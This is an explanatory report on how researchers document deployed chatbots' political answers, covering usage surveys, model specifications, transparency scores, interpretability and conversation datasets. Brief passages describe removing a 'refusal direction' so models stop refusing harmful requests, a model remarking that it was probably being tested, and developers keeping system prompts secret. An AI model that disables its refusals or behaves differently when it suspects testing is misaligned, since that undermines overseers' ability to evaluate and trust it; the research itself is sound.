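# Documenting the behaviour of deployed chatbots and its effects on public debate

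## What a deployed chatbot is and how many people ask it about public affairs

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text one fragment at a time. People use them to get recipes, do homework, write computer code, follow the news, check a claim about a candidate or find out how to vote. Their developers disclose only part of how the chatbots produce answers, so researchers and journalists have begun to study the chatbots from outside. They collect real conversations, ask the chatbots controlled questions repeatedly over months, and run experiments on the people who read the answers.

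Much of that work depends on the distinction between a model and a deployed chatbot, which people ignore in everyday speech. The model is the trained network that generates text. The deployed chatbot is the product people use, which combines a model with standing instructions, filters, web search, memory and an interface. The same model can be used in several products and produce different answers in each.

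### How an answer comes about

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports Claude's reply to a question about when the 2026 election in Michigan's 4th congressional district takes place and how to vote in it. The reply gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted it could have missed both. Such an error can enter at several points.

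In pre-training, the first stage, the developer gathers a very large body of text and has the network repeatedly predict the next fragment, adjusting the network's internal values so that its predictions match the text more closely. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly. It has learned a good deal about Michigan elections, but only from documents that existed when the developer stopped collecting text, and those probably contain far more about the 2022 and 2024 elections than about one still to come. A model relying on pre-training alone could easily give an old deadline for the new election.

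A network in this state completes text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to do so. People or other models write example answers and compare rival answers, and the developer adjusts the network towards the preferred ones. The company's preferences shape the answers at this stage, so the voter might receive a confident list of dates or a vaguer reply that sends her to the state's election office. Post-training can also influence how models handle political opinion. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cite research in which exposure to diverse viewpoints during post-training led models to summarise several positions instead of taking one.

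Before the voter's first message, the model receives a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions. The prompt may supply today's date (without which the model can hardly identify the next election), set the tone, or require a link to an official site whenever someone asks about voting. A company can rewrite the prompt without retraining the model, and according to Metaxa and Engler, companies do not consistently disclose such changes.

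The voter's message comes next, along with the conversation so far. A question in Spanish, a misnumbered district or a remark about having moved last month would each change the text the model works from. If the product has memory, it also adds details from earlier conversations, such as the voter's job, home town or preference for short answers. An old address could lead the model to answer for the wrong district, and a preference for short answers could lead it to omit the registration deadline.

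If the product includes web search, software also fetches pages that match the question and adds their text to the model's input. This can correct an outdated deadline, provided the fetched page is current and accurate. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations now write pages to get chatbots to repeat them, a practice known as generative engine optimization.

Filters, often called guardrails, are separate programs that check the user's message and the chatbot's reply and can change or block either. Google at first restricted Gemini's responses about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. Under such a restriction, the Michigan voter may get no deadline, and an outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether it comes from a filter, the system prompt or post-training.

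The answer also depends on chance, because the model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random from among the likely ones. Two people who type the same question at the same time can therefore get different answers. The interface determines how prominently sources appear beside the text, which affects how easily the voter can check the date.

*LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer from the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, which Engler directs, covers a similar list of interventions and treats a model's political outputs as the result of developers' choices. This is a fair description of how the systems are built, but it is less useful for explaining any single answer. Presumably nobody at Anthropic chose a wrong registration deadline for Michigan, and the error could have come from old training text, a poor web page or a search that never ran.

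Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman gave NPR another explanation. A consultancy had run the study behind the Michigan example for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, and Aciman said it did part of its testing through an application programming interface (API), where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. An API lets software query a model. Auditors like it because they can send large numbers of identical prompts and store every reply, but the consumer app or website may add a system prompt, search, memory and filters that the API leaves out. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had tested Claude both ways and found the responses comparable. Results from one route can be applied to the other only if someone has recently compared the two.

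### Four properties that make chatbots hard to study

Metaxa and Engler trace the difficulty to four properties, which they group under the mnemonic DEEP: chatbots are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized.

Dynamic means that answers change, even between announced updates of the model. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, remembered ChatGPT refusing in a single sentence when he once brought up politics. In September 2026 it offered to investigate candidates using criteria he chose. The difference could come from a new model, a rewritten system prompt, a looser filter or the way he worded the question. Dynamic also covers random variation between answers to identical requests. That is an easier problem, because a researcher can average out the variation by asking many times on one day, whereas detecting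 a change over time requires answers from before the change.

Chatbots' answers tend to disappear. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, are lost when the user closes the page, and so are ChatGPT conversations held without logging in. Subscribers may keep a history, but the company holds it. A wrong deadline in a printed voter guide can be documented months later from a surviving copy, but nobody can establish in December how a chatbot would have answered a question in October if no one asked it then.

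The two authors use "embedded" to mean that a model almost never reaches the public alone. Two services may advertise the same model and still behave differently because their guardrails differ. A model that runs on the phone itself, such as Google's Gemini Nano, is also likely to be smaller and less capable than one in a data centre, with less access to other software. The Michigan voter's chatbot might therefore run a search before answering on her laptop but not on her phone.

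Personalization has grown since OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, a feature that Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and others later copied. Johnson told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and he also uses it for meal planning and job hunting. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, advises voters to hide their preferences and use incognito mode so that the chatbot has little information about them. The chatbot also has little information about an auditor who uses a new account, so she may not see the answers Johnson gets.

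Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that search engines and social media feeds share most of these traits. They also have a stake in the matter, because they run their own monitoring project. Still, the second trait is a large part of what makes the others serious. Researchers could study a changing, layered, personalized product years later if somebody had kept a good sample of its answers, and this is the main argument for continuous monitoring.

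### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for news or politics range from 1% to almost half, and much of the variation comes from differences in the questions asked. Two recent surveys of American adults come from Pew Research Center. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey of 5,119 people in February, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) on a survey of 5,273 people in mid-October, shortly before the midterm elections. An earlier Pew survey, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, dates from August 2025. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) used an opt-in panel of US citizens. Outside the United States, the main source is the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). It draws on the institute's annual Digital News Report,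 an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford.

| What respondents reported | Who and when | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use an AI chatbot | US adults, February 2026 | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use AI tools at least weekly | US adult citizens, April 2026 | 39% | YouGov |
| Get news from chatbots often, sometimes or rarely | US adults, August 2025 | 25% | Pew Research Center |
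| Ever use chatbots to get news (yes or no) | US adults, February 2026 | 13% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use AI to get news at least occasionally | Americans, March 2026 | 46% | poll cited by Metaxa and Engler |
| Use chatbots for news weekly | Digital News Report markets, June 2026 | 10% | Reuters Institute |
| AI is the main source of news | Digital News Report markets, June 2026 | 1% | Reuters Institute |
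| Used chatbots for election information | Eligible UK voters, week before the 2024 election | 13% | poll cited by Metaxa and Engler |
| Very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections | US voters, February 2026 | 39% | poll cited by Metaxa and Engler |
| Are using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections | US adults, October 2026 | 8% | Pew Research Center |

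The simplest mistake is to confuse a share of chatbot users with a share of all adults. In February, 86% of chatbot users searched for information with them, which is 42% of all adults. For news, the figures were 27% of users and 13% of all adults. Both NPR articles give the 42% as a share of users, which is roughly half the correct figure of 86%.

The time period a survey question covers matters more. The February survey asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" A yes may come from someone who uses one all day or from someone who opens one twice a year. In a single YouGov sample, 60% had at some time looked up the answer to a question with AI, but only 39% used AI tools in a typical week. The Reuters Institute's weekly measure better captures habitual use. By that measure, use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, reaching 17% in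 the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

Even the choice of answers offered affects the result. In August 2025 a quarter of American adults said they got news from chatbots at least rarely, but six months later only 13% said yes to a yes-or-no question about the same thing. Reported use of ChatGPT grew over roughly the same period, so a real drop of that size is unlikely. In the earlier survey, 16 of the 25 points came from people who chose "rarely", and many such people probably answer "no" when the only other option is "yes". Other polls also find far more occasional users than frequent ones. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults often get news from chatbots and 61% never do. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) describes a Gallup poll from May in which 7% relied on AI tools a great deal or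 a fair amount for news and information and 57% did not use them for news at all. The 46% in the table includes occasional users and comes from a question about AI in general, which may cover more than chatbots.

Even fewer people ask chatbots about elections, though many more say they will. In February 39% of US voters thought it likely that they would consult a chatbot about candidates or elections. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* put the share of voters who would actively seek information from one at 15%. By October 8% of adults were doing so. Voters and adults are different populations, and some people will have turned to a chatbot only in the last days before the election, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a drop. Forecasts of how many voters will use AI for election information should therefore be well below the share who say they intend to.

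Within that 8%, about three-quarters wanted to know where candidates stood, and 71% were checking things they had heard or read elsewhere. Forty per cent asked for suggestions about how to vote. The same share asked about registration, polling places or postal voting, as in the Michigan example. That is about 3% of American adults, or several million people.

All these figures may miss a larger group, the people who read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American adults do so. Someone who reads such a summary when searching for a polling place has received an answer from a language model, but may truthfully tell a pollster that she does not use chatbots. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* makes this point about its own poll, in which only 9% of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make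 a decision as a voter.

Changes in question wording also complicate comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) changed "past week" to "past 7 days", among other revisions, and warns that such changes may affect what people report. Pew's overall figure rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot and in 2026 whether they ever do. The older wording is broader, so the real growth was, if anything, probably larger.

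A survey of use can't show whether the Michigan voter got the right deadline. That is part of the first of three questions, what answers chatbots give, which requires records of real conversations and repeated tests. The second question is what effects those answers have, such as whether she then missed the deadline, and whether she would have missed it anyway after reading something else. Answering it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the chatbot. The third is what companies, regulators and voters should do in the meantime. That depends partly on evidence about the first two questions and partly on a judgement about whether acting too early or too late would do more harm.

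## What company documents and interpretability reveal, and what they leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long specifications of how their chatbots should behave. Many large developers also issue system cards, which report the tests they ran before releasing a model, and release notes about later changes. A few publish system prompts, and some announce special rules for questions about voting before big elections. These documents help outsiders work out what a company meant its chatbot to do, but they contain very few of the answers that real users received. If Claude gave a Michigan voter the wrong registration deadline, the voter could read everything Anthropic has published and still not know what went wrong.

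### Behaviour specifications

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explains that every rule has a level of authority, which determines what the model should do when instructions conflict. Neither users nor outside developers can override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm and illegality. Most other rules are defaults. A user can change the chatbot's tone or style just by the way she writes, but the chatbot should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed to.

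Under the Spec, if a user mentions that she usually votes Republican and then asks what tariffs do to prices, ChatGPT may adjust its manner, but its account of the facts should stay the same unless she asks for a partisan one. Anyone can test that by asking the question with and without the remark. Without the Spec, OpenAI could answer a critical audit by claiming that it had intended the difference. OpenAI similarly writes that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision with a stronger commitment to discussing ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", so an auditor has to judge each answer by the edition in force at the time.

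Other commitments are harder to check. OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity intentionally, but outsiders cannot see every system message or know the intention behind it. In the October edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also promises further transparency when it significantly adapts its models' behaviour, for instance through system messages or because of local laws. If OpenAI does not announce such a change, someone else has to notice it before anyone can object.

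Anthropic calls its specification a constitution and published a much longer version in January 2026. It writes the constitution mainly for Claude and uses it in training, whereas OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude by default to give balanced information, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer its own opinions. Loaded terms and opinions are fairly easy to spot, but balance is much harder to judge. It is similarly hard to judge whether ChatGPT meets OpenAI's stated aim, quoted by Metaxa and Engler, that it "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Two graders who accept that aim can still disagree about whether an answer on abortion should give each side equal space.

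OpenAI acknowledges that its products can differ from the Spec. It usually aims for the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, so training may not have caught up. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use. A model may give the right answers in training for reasons nobody intended, then behave wrongly in new situations. The Spec covers only the model, not memory, monitoring or other parts of the product.

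OpenAI built a set of test scenarios to measure part of this gap. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the scenarios, which cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, but concedes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent rules. A handful of examples can reveal that a model has misunderstood a rule, but not how often ChatGPT breaks it in ordinary use. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they make models adhere to their specifications and report how far they succeed. That would be an improvement, although developers would still be reporting on their own models and would have the most to lose from bad results.

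### System prompts, release notes and system cards

A published system prompt is more concrete than a specification, because it is text that the model receives. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, report that most developers keep their system prompts secret and often instruct the model not to reveal them. They accept that there can be good reasons for secrecy, since attackers can use a prompt to find ways round the safeguards and companies may want to protect their methods.

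xAI publishes prompts for its chatbot Grok together with a history of edits, and Neumann and colleagues followed one of them through a week in July 2025. On 9 July xAI deleted an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar one. On 15 July it removed a line permitting vulgarity and told Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. An auditor who put political questions to Grok on 8 July and another who did so on 16 July would have tested different instructions, even if the model underneath was the same.

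A researcher who has both the old and new prompts can send the same questions through the API with each one and see whether the answers differ. No other company document brings an outsider so close to testing what caused a change in a chatbot's behaviour. The test depends on the published prompts matching the ones in use, and it has the usual limits of testing through an API.

Release notes are vaguer and may be incomplete. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 developers and found that all published a log of changes, but six, including Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, did not disclose how they number and retire versions. Without that information, a researcher may be unable to tell whether two answers given a month apart came from the same model.

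A system card lists the capabilities and risks a company tested before launch and the model's scores. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 developers published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four published the results of pre-release risk evaluations at launch. Two disclosed the code and prompts needed to repeat the capability tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a high score may partly reflect questions the model had already seen.

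Even a repeatable test can lead to a careless conclusion. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the system card for OpenAI's 2026 flagship model, criticises OpenAI for basing broad claims about alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) on scores from routine tasks: "If you mean 'better on the evals,' say that." The same advice would apply to a company that called its model safe for elections because the model had done well on a list of election questions.

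Election policies contain some of the easiest promises to test. In January 2024 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would direct people to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, when they asked certain procedural questions about voting in the United States. Anyone could check this by asking where to vote and looking for the link. Google also announced restrictions on Gemini's election answers that year, but people had to try questions to find out which ones the restrictions covered.

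Asking a chatbot about its own rules is a poor substitute for reading these documents. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) compares the public statements of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek with their chatbots' answers to five questions about users' rights and welfare. GPT-4o's answer was that OpenAI did not train future models on conversations unless users opted in, while GPT-5's was that it might do so unless they opted out. A user would have to read OpenAI's terms to find out which was right. The paper acknowledges that chatbots are not designed to give verified information about themselves.

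### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, gives a company one point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses. Of these items, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it.

For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies about their flagship models as of May that year. Seven companies prepared reports. The team compiled reports for six others from public information, using an AI agent to search for material the researchers had missed. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

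The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, but all three sell mainly to businesses, and probably few voters ask their models about an election. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, declined to take part. The table shows the scores Wan and colleagues gave five developers of well-known consumer chatbots, and the share of points each earned in three areas.

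| Developer and model | Total out of 100 | Rules for model behaviour | Release and versions | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 75% | 88% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 75% | 63% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 75% | 63% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 developers | 41 | 67% | 69% | 25% |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43, but 46 fits the published average.)

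Companies are much more willing to publish rules for their models than information about how people use them. Even xAI, which tied for last place overall, earned three of the four points for behaviour rules. Those points are fairly easy to earn, since a company gets the one for system prompts by publishing the default prompt for a single channel. Companies also earn them for disclosing rules, whether or not their models follow them. Usage information matters more for public debate, but no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. An outsider who found an error in Gemini's voting advice could not estimate from Google's disclosures how many people had seen it.

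The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025. Changes in method explain some of the drop. In 2023 the team relied on information that was already public. In 2024 it asked companies for reports, and the new facts they disclosed account for much of the rise. For 2025 the team introduced 55 new items, derived 36 from old ones and kept only nine unchanged, and it made several requirements stricter. The drop is therefore weak evidence that companies have become more secretive.

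Some better evidence comes from AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74% to 30%. This comparison does not depend on the index's items, but the team contacted a different and larger group of companies in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, all prepared their own reports in 2024 and seven did in 2025. Companies' willingness to cooperate has probably declined, but by less than the fall from 74% to 30% suggests.

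The 2025 edition, published that December, still appears to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article from October, reports its results as current and warns that the criteria changed. The companies have since replaced the models scored in the 2025 edition.

### What interpretability can explain

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs from its internal computations, so they might supply what the documents lack. Developers do much of the most detailed work themselves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They trained a second network, which was easier to interpret, to imitate the model's internal steps. They then used it to draw graphs showing how features, which correspond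 roughly to concepts, influenced one another as the model produced an answer.

The researchers then tested the graphs by intervening in the model. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features related to Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

The team also examined refusals. During post-training, the model seems to have combined many narrower features for harmful requests, learned in pre-training, into a general one that helps to trigger a refusal. A separate circuit makes the model decline by default to answer questions about a person, and features for familiar names switch that default off. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found a simpler mechanism in 13 open models. When they removed one pattern from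 a model's internal activity, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added the pattern, it refused harmless ones.

Researchers with full access to a model can sometimes establish what happened inside it when it refused a request, but in 2025 they often could not. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure may well be out of date, because work has continued since, including a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues on verbalizable representations, which are internal states a model can put into words. Lack of access will remain the main difficulty for outsiders even as methods improve.

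In September 2025, Metaxa and Engler's monitoring project recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals of prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. The rate returned to normal a week later. To explain one of those refusals, a researcher would need the model version running that day, the filters' logs, and the complete text the model received, including the system prompt and any search results. She would then rerun the request, changing one element at a time until the refusal disappeared.

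OpenAI could attempt this if it had kept the records, but an outsider has only the question and the refusal. She cannot apply Anthropic's or Arditi's methods to GPT-5 because they require the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which OpenAI does not publish. If a filter blocked the question before it reached the model, the model did no relevant computation.

Outside researchers can study open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025 Anthropic released tools for drawing its attribution graphs on such models, so a university group can trace a refusal on its own computers. But a hosted chatbot built on the same model may refuse for a different reason, and no interpretability result of this kind lets an outsider explain why ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini refused to answer a particular political question.

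Even if a complete trace showed OpenAI that the abortion prompts had activated a feature for harmful requests, the public would still want to know whether staff had adjusted the model with the Texas debate in mind or an unrelated update had changed the feature by accident. The company's internal messages and training records would help answer that more than the model's activations would.

### The case for describing behaviour first

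Rahwan and colleagues made the general case for starting from observation in *Machine behaviour*, published in Nature in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. They pointed out that outsiders can often see only the inputs and outputs of commercial AI systems. They also argued that studying the code or the model in isolation is not enough, because a system's behaviour depends on the people and surroundings it encounters. Biologists have long studied animals this way, and they learned a great deal about how gulls and bees behave before anyone could trace the nerve cells involved.

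The paper borrows four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen set out in 1963. For GPT-5's refusals, mechanism concerns what produced them, which could be a filter, the system prompt or the model itself. Development concerns how the system came to refuse, perhaps because raters preferred cautious answers during post-training. Function concerns the purpose the refusals serve, which for a company might be staying out of a political row. Evolution concerns what the system inherited from earlier ones, since developers reuse models and copy each other's methods. People can ask these questions about the September refusals only because someone was recording GPT-5's answers every week.

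Observation can support some claims about a chatbot better than others. "GPT-5 refused more of our abortion prompts this week than last week" is a description, which observation alone can support if the researcher asked often enough to rule out chance. "GPT-5 will refuse such prompts next week" is a prediction, which also depends on next week's prompts resembling the tested ones and on OpenAI changing nothing relevant. Here the prediction would have failed, because the refusals soon subsided. "GPT-5 refused because OpenAI was reacting to the Texas debate" is an explanation, which outside observation cannot establish. Metaxa and Engler write that such shifts may be signs of internal policy decisions but cannot prove a causal link.

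A sceptic could reply that even the descriptions are worth little. A chatbot that handles 500 election questions well may fail on the next one because of a small change in wording. OpenAI has admitted that models can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons, which makes this more plausible. A researcher who does not know what caused a failure also cannot say when it will happen again. Models can recognise tests too, and Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested.

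The argument about causes goes too far, because an auditor controls what she sends and can therefore run experiments. She can ask one question many times, adding at random a remark that the user votes Republican. If the answers with the remark differ on average from those without it, the remark caused the difference. She still will not know which component produced the difference. An engineer needs to know that to fix the problem, and a regulator needs to know it to establish what the company intended. An election office does not need to know it. If a chatbot is giving out the wrong registration deadline, the office can warn voters the same day.

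The argument about untested questions is stronger, but careful sampling partly answers it. If a researcher draws 300 questions at random from those voters ask and the chatbot refuses none, she can be 95% confident that it was refusing fewer than about 1% of such questions at the time. But 1% of a million questions is still 10,000 refusals, so even a well-designed audit can miss rare failures, some of which may be serious. The calculation also requires a fair sample of voters' questions, which she cannot draw without some record of real conversations.

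## What records of real conversations show

A researcher could draw a fair sample of voters' questions from the conversations held by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but outsiders normally cannot see them. Some researchers instead offer people a free chatbot in exchange for their transcripts, or use logs from sites where people compare models. Others collect conversations that users have made public, or ask users to donate their histories. Companies also analyse their own logs and publish the totals. Each method leaves out different people, and the share of political conversations varies several-fold between collections.

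### Where the conversations come from

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, the largest public collection of chatbot conversations, by putting two free chatbots online in 2023, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account but had to agree to the collection and release of their conversations before typing anything. The team removed names, phone numbers and similar details, replaced IP addresses with codes, and kept each user's country and state. The first release held about a million conversations, and a later one holds 4.8 million.

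WildChat leaves out people who only use ChatGPT's own app, as well as anyone unwilling to have a conversation published. The people it does include were unusual. Requests for facts made up only 6% of a sample of English conversations, while a category covering assistance and creative writing made up 62%. *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out that the set-up may attract people with sensitive or forbidden tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They also found that 39% of its conversations began with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others, which suggests that software sent many of them. One such text, instructions for a chatbot called Zexy in a gaming group, appears about 200,000 times. WildChat's two chatbots ran on OpenAI's API, so their answers may differ from those ChatGPT gave in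 its own app.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations from April to August 2023. They come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people can ask two anonymous models the same question and compare the answers, and from the demonstration page of the Vicuna model. The released version redacts personal details and gives no locations. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in them. Someone who asks about abortion there may want to know whether the model will refuse, and probably few people there have an ordinary need for the answer.

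ChatGPT and its rivals let users create a public link to a conversation. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 142,808 conversations gathered from such links on five chatbots. Unlike WildChat, the dataset contains answers from the consumer products, including the sources cited. But it includes only conversations that users chose to share and the researchers could find, and few people are likely to share a question about their own benefits claim. It also contains few conversations from some products. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 94,086 from ChatGPT in one version of the dataset and only 911 from Claude. Privacy is a less obvious problem because the pages were already public, but a user who sent a link to a friend may not have expected researchers to read it.

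Donated chat histories reflect everyday use better than WildChat, whose users knew from their first message that researchers would read what they wrote. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their histories and share them. These contained 138,000 conversations going back as far as December 2022, so the donors had written much of the material before anyone asked to see it.

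The donors came from a website for paid research participants and needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded occasional users. Only four of the 300 were 65 or older. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) also paid for donations, from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Some people will refuse to donate at any price, and those who agree may hold back what embarrasses them. A browser plugin described in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) lets users withhold individual conversations.

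Donated histories are also hard to publish. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of the conversations, most often about places, family and health. They do not share the histories with third parties and plan to delete them within three years of the project's end.

Companies can sample their own users without asking for volunteers. Hicke and Tomlinson did this at Microsoft with Copilot conversations from 2024. Software removed personal details, a language model classified the conversations, and the researchers published only figures that combined more than 200 users. Such a study omits users of rival chatbots, and this one covered only the English-language version of Copilot. Outsiders cannot check how the model classified the conversations or use the data to answer new questions. They can do both with the public datasets, but those are much less representative.

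### How often people bring up politics

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, combined WildChat, LMSYS-Chat and ShareChat and removed templates and duplicate messages, leaving 4.30 million conversations. Zu counts a message as political if it concerns real-world public power or the business of government. This includes elections, wars, court rulings and requests for help with official forms, but excludes fiction and office politics. A conversation counts as political if at least one of the user's messages does.

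A small language model first discarded messages with no plausible political content. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 then separately labelled each remaining message with its topic, what the user wanted done and any political position the user expressed. Neither model received the chatbots' replies. The main results use GPT-4.1-mini's labels, with Claude's as a check.

Zu compared the labels with human coding of 3,000 messages and found 85% agreement. The models found 92% of the messages that humans considered political, but humans rejected 23% of those the models had labelled political. Zu concludes that the method is more likely to overcount political messages than to undercount them. This may not hold for the full collection, because political messages were far more common among the 3,000 than they would be in a random sample. Humans also found about nine political messages (1.1%) among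 810 that the first model had discarded. The first model presumably discards the great majority of all messages, so if it makes the same error throughout, the missed messages amount to about 1% of the total, compared with the roughly 3% that the method labels political. The true share of political conversations could therefore be higher or lower than the published one.

That published share is 3.9%, but the datasets differ widely.

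| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations analysed | 3,176,122 | 991,075 | 129,337 |
| Conversations with political content | 3.3% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| Political messages seeking information, writing help or document processing | 95% | 89% | 74% |
| Political messages arguing or mobilising | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| Political conversations in which the user takes a position | 8% | 11% | 28% |

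Most political messages were practical requests. Across the three datasets, 65% of political messages sought information or an explanation, 13% asked for help with writing, and 12% asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Only 9% offered an opinion or argument. When Zu left out government services, document processing and help with official procedures, practical requests still made up 88% of the remaining messages.

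Practical requests are not always neutral, however. One of the study's examples of information seeking contains the claim that French orders to leave the country are almost never enforced. The coding scheme also counts fact-checking as information seeking, so it cannot distinguish users who want to learn about a policy from those who want points to use in an argument.

Elections accounted for only 4.8% of political conversations in WildChat, or roughly one in 600 of all WildChat conversations. Policy and government services each accounted for about 19% of the political conversations.

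In WildChat, 2.6% of conversations with a single user message were political, compared with 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Zu takes this difference as a sign that people work through political problems step by step. It may only reflect the counting rule, since a longer conversation has more chances to include a political message. If every message independently had a 2.6% chance of being political, about a quarter of eleven-message conversations would count as political.

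### Before and after the 2024 election result

WildChat is the only one of the three datasets with both dates and locations, so Zu used it to test whether a political event changes what people write. The Associated Press called the US presidential race for Donald Trump on 6 November 2024. People had known the election date for months, and interest would have been rising anyway, but they didn't know the result in advance.

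Zu compared conversations just before the call with those just after it, using a method called regression discontinuity in time. The method fits one line to the period before the event and another to the period after, then measures the gap between the lines at the moment of the event:

Y = α + τD + β₁r + β₂Dr + ε

Y is the outcome, such as whether a political conversation contains the user's opinion. r is the time since the call, negative beforehand, and D is 0 before the call and 1 after it. The two β terms allow a different slope on each side, α is the level just before the call, τ is the jump at the call, and ε is the remaining variation. Conversations closer to the call get more weight, and the main estimates use six to ten days on either side. If nothing else changed abruptly at that moment, τ is the effect of the result.

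Among US users, the share of conversations with political content rose by 3.9 percentage points. Within political conversations, the share containing an opinion rose by 8.5 points and the share with emotionally charged language by 6.4 points. The opinions also became more hostile and extreme. Outside the United States, political content rose by 1 point, but Zu found no clear change in opinions or tone. A worldwide fault in the service or the classifier would probably have affected both groups.

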